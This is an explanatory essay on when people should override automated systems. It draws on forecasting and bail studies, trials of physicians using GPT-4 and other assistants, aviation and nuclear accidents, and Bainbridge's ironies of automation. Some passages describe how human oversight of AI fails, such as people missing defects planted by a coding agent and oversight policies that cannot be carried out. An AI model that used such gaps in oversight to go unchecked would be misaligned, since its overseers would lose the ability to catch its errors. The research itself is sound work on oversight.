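Both studies raise the question of how often a person who overrules a formula knows something decisive that the formula leaves out. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) retells the standard example of such knowledge, which the psychologist Paul Meehl gave in 1954. Suppose a formula is usually right about who will go to the cinema. If you know that someone it expects to go has just broken a leg, you should ignore the formula for that person. A sales forecaster might similarly know about a supply shortage or a planned promotion.

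The broken-leg example is persuasive because the fact is certain, the formula ignores it, and it almost determines the outcome by itself. Most facts that make people want to override a formula are weaker evidence. A bail judge may feel that an out-of-state address is just as decisive, but it does little to predict whether the defendant will return to court.

In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, which CogSci Summaries excerpts, Meehl accepted that a clinician could beat a formula by spotting a rare fact, such as a broken leg. But clinicians who were free to depart from the formula "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", and were more accurate overall when they stuck to it.

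None of these studies gives a general rate at which people recognize a real broken leg, and the rate probably varies a lot with the kind of information. In laboratory studies of forecasting, people use extra numerical data poorly and do not improve with practice. Business students who received rumors about future movements did much better, making good use of the true ones and quickly recognizing the false ones. One likely reason is that a forecaster soon finds out whether a rumor was true, while a judge who jails someone never learns what that person would have done.

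The bail study comes closest to testing for broken legs in real decisions. Angelova and colleagues built a second program that predicted what the better judges would do, using only the information available to the original program. The better judges outperformed this imitation, so they were probably using helpful information that the program lacked. A similar imitation of the worse judges outperformed them. Those judges would have done better by applying their own habits consistently and ignoring whatever else caught their attention.

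### People working with AI models

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system performed alone and together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of them tested how well people override AI.

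On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

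These results are mostly out of date for AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories. The loss may have been fading even within the sample, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

Trials with language models have mostly involved doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a version of GPT designed for collaboration, which set out where its conclusions matched theirs and where they differed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology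 questions, then saw answers and sources from an assistant called CORA and could change their own answers. The table compares these trials with two of the older experiments. The figure for CORA alone comes from adding up the study's published counts.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (older experiment) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs (older experiment) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
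| Diagnosing written cases, with GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosing written cases, with the collaborative GPT | 75% | 90% | 82% to 85% |
| Answering dermatology questions, with CORA | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |

In all three medical trials the AI alone scored highest, although in the second its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant. The GPT-4 trial did not test why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a later trial in which GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care, but the doctors who used it took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone.

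The dermatology study gives the figures needed to apply the rule for when overrides are worthwhile. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, so *d* was about 0.34. CORA was right in the other 644, but the physicians still ended up wrong in 67 of them, so *f* was about 0.10. Giving the physicians the last word is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of a rescue is more than about 2.2 times the harm of a wrong override. That may well be true for a missed melanoma, but probably not for a choice between two similar creams. The physicians were also answering exam-style questions with no patient to examine, so they had little chance of noticing a decisive fact that CORA lacked.

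How the machine presents its answer affects how many of its errors people catch. Physicians who had the right answer before CORA offered a wrong one kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of CORA's sources supported the wrong answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought a source did.

In other tasks, people trust the machine too little. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how well people spot lies with help from a model that was right 90 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 76 percent, and would have been about 89 percent if they had copied its answers.

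Even when people could help, it is hard to know when to ask them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on reading, factual and reasoning questions and on detecting deception. The model was right 68.9 percent of the time. On another 8.9 percent of the questions, the model was wrong and people were right, so always choosing the correct answer when the two differed could have raised the score to nearly 78 percent. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and the best method tried, sending questions to people when the model seemed unsure, scored only 69.3 percent.

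None of these trials used the strongest models of late 2026, which leave people fewer errors to catch. But people can contribute without making the final decision. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that gains are well documented when people and an AI judge independently and a statistical rule combines their answers.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

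On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The pilots then have to fly the maneuvers themselves. The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the events second by second in its 2004 report.

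At 21:34:42 UTC, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, alerted the crews to nearby traffic. Seven seconds later a controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict too late, told the Tupolev to descend. At 21:34:56, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction, but the captain followed the controller, who then repeated the instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

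This case reverses the broken-leg example, because the machines had information that the controller lacked. Each TCAS unit had data on which way the other aircraft had been told to go, but the controller couldn't see the TCAS orders. He was also working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual warning that should have alerted him, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him by phone.

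The Tupolev's crew had a reason to obey the controller, because their operating manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an extra. The investigators listed such incomplete and contradictory rules among the causes. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it. Pilots kept control of the aircraft, and the industry also improved the software's ability to reverse an instruction when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

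### The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, turned down a safety system that was working correctly. A presidential commission under John Kemeny investigated the accident and published its account in October 1979. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March that year, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out through it.

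A light on the control panel made it look as if the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that held it open. About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which pushed roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The operators could see the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, but no instrument showed the level around the core. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill up, because they could then lose control of the pressure, so they shut down one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction of its earlier rate.

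The core overheated, and about half of it melted. At 6:22 a.m. the operators finally closed a second valve in the same line, which stopped the leak.

The commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. A lock that kept them from turning it down for the first hour would have saved the reactor. That supports limiting intervention, but it does little to support removing the operators, since they also closed the second valve. Their mistake was predictable. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve had stuck open and operators had cut back the same kind of cooling. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned colleagues in writing about the danger, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning.

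### The cockpit door on Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The copilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, and the autopilot began the descent. According to the 2016 report by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), the cockpit recorder then picked up the buzzer for requesting entry, knocking, muffled voices, and violent blows on the door. Controllers called repeatedly and got no answer. An automatic warning to pull up sounded. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

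The 2015 crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 is a strong argument for removing human control. The copilot crashed the aircraft deliberately. The autopilot followed his settings, and the ground-warning system could only sound an alarm.

But human intervention could also have saved the aircraft, and a device for preventing interference kept the captain from stepping in. Airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code, but anyone inside could refuse them entry with a switch that also disabled the keypad for several minutes. The switch made sense as protection against a hijacker who had forced a flight attendant to reveal the code, but its designers had assumed that the dangerous person would be outside the cockpit.

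Within days, the European aviation safety agency recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, and it relaxed the advice the following year. A second person can stop a harmful intervention while the controls stay in place, but that person could also be the one who does harm.

### Air France 447 after the autopilot let go

It is only partly fair to cite Air France 447, as people often do, as an example of pilots crashing a sound aircraft, because the trouble began before anyone had done anything wrong. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. According to the BEA's 2012 report, the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 and the automatic thrust soon followed. The flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling.

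One of the two copilots then took over and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings were reliable again within about a minute, but by then the crew had lost track of what the aircraft was doing. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without anyone mentioning it. Later the measured speed dropped so low that the computers rejected it as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back on. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

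The autopilot had already disconnected when the copilot took his disastrous action, so he was not overriding a system that was right. Removing the pilots from this A330 would have left no one flying it. To do without them, a designer would first have to build a system that could keep the aircraft level without airspeed data. Such a system would also have given the pilots much less opportunity to make a mistake.

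### A jet that takes over from its pilot

Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that can override the pilot. The system continually predicts the path the jet would take if it began an escape maneuver at that moment, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When there is almost no time left to escape, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the jet is clear.

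Its engineers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding the ground third, which is why the system waits so long to act. A pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up already, so if the jet is still heading for the ground in the last second or two, the pilot has probably lost consciousness or lost track of where the ground is. The pilot can also cancel the maneuver.

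In 2016 the Air Force released cockpit video of a student who had blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona. The jet rolled over and dived at more than 600 knots while an instructor in another F-16 shouted at the student to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive before the student could. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has credited the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

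This impressive record shows that a machine can judge one narrow kind of emergency better than a pilot. The pilot still does everything else, so the record doesn't show that the F-16 would be safer without one. The same design might not have prevented the Germanwings crash, because a pilot determined to hit the ground can cancel the automatic recovery.

### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigations can make human intervention look more harmful than it is, because they start with an accident. When a pilot overrides a machine and the aircraft crashes, investigators may spend years working out why, but when the override prevents a crash, there may be nothing to investigate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people step in 1,000 times, preventing an accident on 50 occasions, causing one on 5 and making no difference the rest of the time. The accident files will contain the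 5 and none of the 50, and anyone who read only the files would conclude that people should not intervene. The bias would exist with almost any other numbers.

The investigation of Air France 447 documented some of the successful interventions that usually go unnoticed. The BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which aircraft of the same family had temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings. Those crews kept control and continued their flights. Their cases came to light mainly because a later crew failed, and hardly anyone outside aviation has heard of them.

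The bias can also favor people, because they seldom report a needless takeover that does no damage, so the files understate how often people interfere for no reason. The F-16 figures have their own bias, since the manufacturer has an incentive to publicize the pilots its system saved, and the count depends on someone's judgment of which pilots would otherwise have hit the ground.

Experiments avoid much of this because they count every decision, good or bad, but the researcher picks the questions and usually gives the person no information that the machine lacks. Confidential reporting schemes, such as the one NASA has run for American aviation since 1976, pick up some near misses, but only if somebody decides to report them. For the Überlingen collision, the missing comparison is with the other nights when a controller spotted two aircraft on crossing paths and moved one before TCAS had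 reason to sound an alert.

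## Why removing people leaves the designer's errors uncorrected

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave two replies to designers who want to eliminate unreliable operators. First, designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. Second, designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person every task they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often the hard ones, and little help in doing them.

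Bainbridge had no figures for designer errors, and her case rests mainly on what happens to the people who remain in the system. She wrote that people who had collected such figures were reluctant to publish them, because some errors get reported more readily than others and experts disagree about where an error began. At Three Mile Island, for example, one investigator might blame the operators for cutting back the emergency pumps, and another might blame whoever designed the misleading valve light.

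### Skills that fade

An experienced operator can change a plant's output level smoothly by hand with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and overcorrects, making the output swing up and down. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may become a novice again. The operator also usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

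Knowledge fades in the same way, and an operator also needs a sense of the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who use AI agents for work they have never learned to do themselves.

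Recent evidence from medicine is mixed. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In examinations done without the software, they found precancerous growths 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of that drop.

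Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, and afterward they were not clearly better or worse than at the start. The Norwegian trial has the stronger design, so rapid skill loss looks less likely than it did from the Polish figures. But both studies are a weak test of Bainbridge's claim, because the doctors kept steering the instrument and searching the screen, whereas the operators she described had stopped doing the job.

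### Watching for something that rarely happens

Citing experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

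A related problem is automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it is usually right. This tends to get worse as the machine improves, because a supervisor who has found nothing wrong for years has little reason to keep looking. The supervisor may also be unable to judge the machine's decisions. If a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, it makes little sense to rely on the operator to check its decisions.

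In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes put a defect in the code. Participants readily spotted the defect when it made a check fail, but often missed it and remained highly confident when the code passed. Some ran only generic tests, and others misread evidence of the defect. They were still checking the agent's work, so boredom can't be the whole explanation.

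Governments often require human oversight without showing that anyone can do it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies call for, and warned that requiring it can make a flawed system look acceptable.

### Faults that automation hides

Suppose the boiler in a house with a thermostat is slowly failing. The thermostat runs it longer each day to keep the room at 20 degrees, so nobody notices. Then one cold night the temperature starts to fall even though the boiler is running constantly, because by then it can barely produce heat. Someone operating the boiler by hand would have noticed weeks earlier that it had to run longer and longer.

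Bainbridge called this camouflage, and a China Airlines Boeing 747 nearly crashed because of it in 1985. Donald Norman (1989) recounts in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the outer right engine slowly lost power, which should have turned the aircraft to the right. The autopilot compensated until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, badly damaged. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and should also monitor for unusual changes in whatever they are correcting.

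### Blame for the person who stays

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error. Elish points out that designers and managers are human too, but "human error" in such reports generally means the operator's error.

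Elish's recent example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Federal investigators reported two months later that the car's software had failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software drove. By then the local police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could face charges. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

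The blame placed on Vasquez was only partly misplaced. Vasquez's job was to take over in an emergency, and the federal safety board named Vasquez's failure as the main cause. Prosecutors alleged that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, which Vasquez had denied to investigators. But Uber had given Vasquez alone the kind of monitoring task that Bainbridge thought nobody could do for long.

People don't always blame the nearest human. Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports three experiments in which participants often blamed a machine driver as much as a human in the same role.

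Courts can't assign fault to an AI, because a machine is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving AI, and 36 percent of them assigned some to the AI. When the researchers then ruled the AI out, some of its share went to the person using the AI or to the victim, rather than to the company that had deployed it, in between 27 and 73 percent of these cases, depending on the method of counting. If an inquiry stops at the operator, the company has little reason to change the design, and the next operator gets the same faulty machine.

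A developer could accept that people lose their skills, stop watching, miss hidden faults and then take the blame, and conclude that removing them completely may be safer and kinder. These four problems are mainly arguments against leaving somebody partly in charge. The case against a system with no operator therefore has to rest on the designer's errors.

### When there is no operator at all

An unforeseen state is a situation that the designer did not consider. Nobody can list such states in advance, because listing one means foreseeing it. Testing every combination of known conditions isn't practical either. A system with 30 conditions, each of which can be on or off, has about 1.07 billion combinations, and testing one per second would take 34 years. Designers therefore sort the combinations into groups they expect to behave alike and test a few from each. That sorting may contain the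 misunderstanding that the tests are supposed to find, and it leaves out any condition that nobody thought of.

A long record of success helps less than one might expect. Suppose a system has completed *n* runs without failing. If future runs resemble past ones, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so a thousand clean runs put the rate below roughly 0.3 percent. Now suppose that a share *q* of future runs will take place in new conditions:

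overall failure rate = (1 − q)·p_old + q·p_new

The thousand runs are good evidence about *p_old*, the failure rate in familiar conditions, but very weak evidence about *p_new*, the failure rate in new ones. If one run in a hundred involves new conditions and the system fails in half of those, they alone add 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which is more than the 0.3 percent limit that seemed to follow from the record.

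Backup units are the usual protection against failure, and they work well when breakdowns are independent. If each of two units fails independently once in 1,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million. But two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes, so an input that stops one will stop the other. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many units or safeguards at the same time. Even if only a tenth of each unit's failures have a shared cause, the pair will fail about once in 10,000 flights, a hundred times as often as if all the failures were independent.

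### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket exploded on its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion to a design error that disabled both of the rocket's inertial reference units, which measured its angle and movement so that the main computer could steer. One unit was active and the other was a running spare, with identical hardware and software. Their design was almost the same as on the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

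Part of the reused program aligned the unit before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, this allowed the launch team to restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

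The alignment program calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert.

The designers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and added protection for four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, and reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal value on Ariane 5. Nobody had checked it against the new rocket's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification.

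Even then, the error did not have to destroy the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind. That makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault, since a healthy spare can take over, but here the spare had the same fault.

| Seconds after the main engine's ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| About 7 | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit shuts down |
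| About 36.75 | The active unit shuts down for the same reason and sends diagnostic data |
| Moments later | The main computer treats the diagnostic data as flight data and swings the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that never happened |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself, about 4 kilometers above the ground |

Only 2.3 seconds passed between the first shutdown and the breakup, so an operator with an override button would not have saved the rocket. Bainbridge herself thought that failures this fast need an automatic response. The useful time for a person to intervene was years earlier, in 1992, when the engineers dropped their plan to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight and decided to use software stand-ins. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, including the real units could have revealed the fault. The board also criticized treating software as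 correct until it is shown to be faulty, and recommended assuming it is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

### Correcting every unit at once

Defenders of full automation can argue that once engineers correct a program, every later copy has the correction. After the Ariane failure, the European Space Agency promised in its statement *Ariane 501* (1996) to switch off the alignment program after lift-off, stop the units from shutting down when they detected a fault, test them with realistic trajectories, and re-examine the rest of the rocket's software. Getting a correction to every operator is harder. The warning about cutting back emergency cooling, for example, never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

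This is a real advantage, and it grows with the fleet. It works best when the first failure does little harm and affects one machine at a time. If 1,000 identical machines meet the same new condition on the same morning, all of them may fail before the designer can learn from the first failure. A faulty update can also reach every machine as quickly as a good one. Someone must also be able to find the fault. The Ariane investigators recovered both units from the swamp and savanna around the launch site, and the active unit held information that the rocket had not transmitted.

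### Norman's case for better feedback

Norman thought critics were wrong to blame "overautomation" for accidents like the near-crash of the 747. He asked readers to imagine a captain handing control to the copilot instead of the autopilot. As the engine weakened, the copilot would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more," and the captain would look into it. The autopilot made the same corrections silently. In Norman's view, the trouble came from automation that could take over the work but could not handle every abnormality or keep the crew informed. He would have accepted either less automation or better automation.

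The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues supports Norman, since people caught the defects that produced a visible warning. But putting the information somewhere in view isn't enough. In another of Norman's cases, a jet was losing fuel from one side, and the autopilot turned the control wheel to keep the wings level. The pilots noticed the tilted wheel only after the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a simulator, the flight engineer failed to notice the tilted wheel despite having read the report of the original incident.

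That raises doubts about a similar recent proposal. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) calls for switches and knobs that move by themselves to show what an automated system is doing, as the autopilot's wheel already did. Such controls may still help, but so far they exist mainly as a concept with early prototypes.

Norman also admitted that nobody knew how to build a machine that would comment on any anomaly, as a good copilot does. A programmer could easily add a warning for engine loss or a fuel leak once somebody had thought of it, but the next problem might involve a different system. Although better feedback makes an operator more useful, a designer who leaves out a warning because the fault seemed impossible makes the same kind of error as the Ariane engineers.

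### Is human variability an asset?

People also fail when something unexpected happens. Norman describes a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach to landing. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to realize what was wrong and correct it, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. People can even have something like a common-cause failure, as when operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island made the same mistake with the same kind of cooling system.

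Two people rarely respond to a surprise in exactly the same way, unlike two copies of a program. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, call this variability an "indispensable asset". They argue that work as designers imagine it will never match work as people do it. People fill the gap by adapting. In one study they cite, anesthesia teams received a new computerized monitor that did not suit heart surgery. Before each operation, the teams rearranged its display so they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen.

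Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker go further and claim that no system could function without such variability. That is too strong, since a thermostat can run for years without it. They also argue from examples rather than new data, and examples of helpful improvising are as easy to find as accidents in which somebody improvised badly. Under the decision rule for overrides, giving people more freedom to adapt can raise both the chance of a rescue and the chance of a harmful intervention.

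The bail study from the previous section is a fairer test because it counted both the judges who did better than the program and those who did worse. Variability seems to have helped the tenth of judges who beat the program and hurt the rest. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves want to keep variability "within acceptable limits", but those limits are hard to find. The anesthesia teams could see right away whether their new screen showed what they needed, while the judges had no such way to learn which of their departures from the program had worked.

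## Aircraft software that overrules pilots

Since 1988, when the Airbus A320 entered service, airlines have flown aircraft whose computers block some of the pilot's commands. The software, called flight-envelope protection, keeps pilots from taking the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. It depends on fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, and the computers move the surfaces on the wings and tail.

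### How a computer refuses a command

The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the air stops following the top of the wing, lift drops sharply, and the aircraft stalls.

Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015) describes how the protection works on the A321, a longer version of the A320. Three sensors measure the angle of attack with small vanes that turn in the airflow, and the computers compare it with two thresholds, AlphaProt and AlphaMax. Once the angle passes AlphaProt, each position of the stick corresponds to a particular angle of attack. The aircraft returns to AlphaProt if the pilot lets go, and goes to AlphaMax and no further if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Both thresholds fall as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of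 sound) rises.

All of this applies in "normal law", the usual mode. After certain failures the system switches to "alternate law", which keeps only some of the protections, or to "direct law", which has none. Air France 447 was in alternate law when it stalled.

Boeing took a different approach with the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, which entered service in 1995.

| Limit | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
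|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | The stick cannot command more than AlphaMax | The control column gets heavier, but the pilot can pull through |
| Bank | The stick cannot command more than 67 degrees | The wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can hold it there |
| Load | The stick cannot command more than 2.5 times the force of gravity | No computer limit |

Airbus sets hard limits, which pilots cannot override, while Boeing sets soft limits, which they can. The argument for a hard limit is that a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick fully back and get nearly all the lift the wing can give, without having to feel for the edge of a stall. Boeing uses soft limits because it believes the pilot should have final authority, since an emergency might require more than the designers allowed for.

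Both sides of the debate can cite the China Airlines 747 that dived in 1985 after its autopilot had masked a failing engine. The crew's recovery subjected the aircraft to about five times the force of gravity and bent its wings. Software that limited the force to 2.5 times gravity would have made the recovery gentler but used up more height. However, a software limit on bank angle might have kept the 747 from rolling over.

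The difference is also smaller than it looks. An Airbus pilot cannot exceed the limits with the stick, but can remove some of them by switching off the units that feed data to the computers, if the pilot knows which ones.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

When Lufthansa 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993, a lock on the A320's braking caused trouble. The lock was simpler than envelope protection but also let software overrule pilots. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how the lock worked. Ground spoilers, the panels that destroy the wings' lift and press the wheels onto the runway, would open only if both main landing-gear legs carried at least 6,300 kilograms or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers, which help the engines slow the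 aircraft, needed weight on both legs.

The lock guards against a reverser opening in flight. In 1991, after the A320 had entered service, a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing over Thailand, and the crash killed all 223 people on board.

The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also leaned the aircraft to the right against a crosswind, but by then much of the wind was behind them. The right wheels touched 770 meters along the 2,800-meter runway. The left wheels came down nine seconds and 755 meters later. Until then the computers registered the aircraft as still in the air. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, got no response and asked his colleague to help. The brakes started working about four seconds after the left wheels touched. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment,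 and a passenger and one of the pilots died.

The crew could not override the lock. They could still have abandoned the landing, but the bump from the right wheels made them think they were firmly down. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the aircraft's design had also affected their actions. It asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

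Such an override might have been enough. The commission calculated that the aircraft needed roughly 310 meters more runway at its average rate of braking, and the aircraft had covered more than twice that distance without spoilers or reversers. But a pilot would have had to realize within a few seconds that the lock was the problem. A more sensitive test for landing would have helped without requiring the pilot to do anything.

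### False data on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the three units supplying its flight data began sending brief false values, or spikes. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains why the other two units did not protect the aircraft.

The flight computers normally averaged the angles of attack from units 1 and 2. If either differed sharply from the other two readings, the computers ignored the new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. That worked for a single spike. On this flight a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers went back to accepting live data. They processed it as a dangerously high angle of attack and pushed the nose down.

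The command lasted less than two seconds. It threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A weaker command followed less than three minutes later. The pilots had been dealing with a stream of mostly false warnings for two minutes before the first command, but they had no indication that the aircraft was about to dive, and no one could have stopped it in time. They recovered the aircraft and diverted to Learmonth, where they landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

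The ATSB praised the crew's response and traced the upset to a design limitation that reviews, simulations and tests in 1991 and 1992 had missed. This was the only known case of the limitation causing an upset in more than 28 million flight hours. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the faulty unit and later redesigned the algorithm. The redesign was the better remedy for this fault, because pilots have little time to override a command that lasts two seconds.

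### The sensors that agreed over Spain

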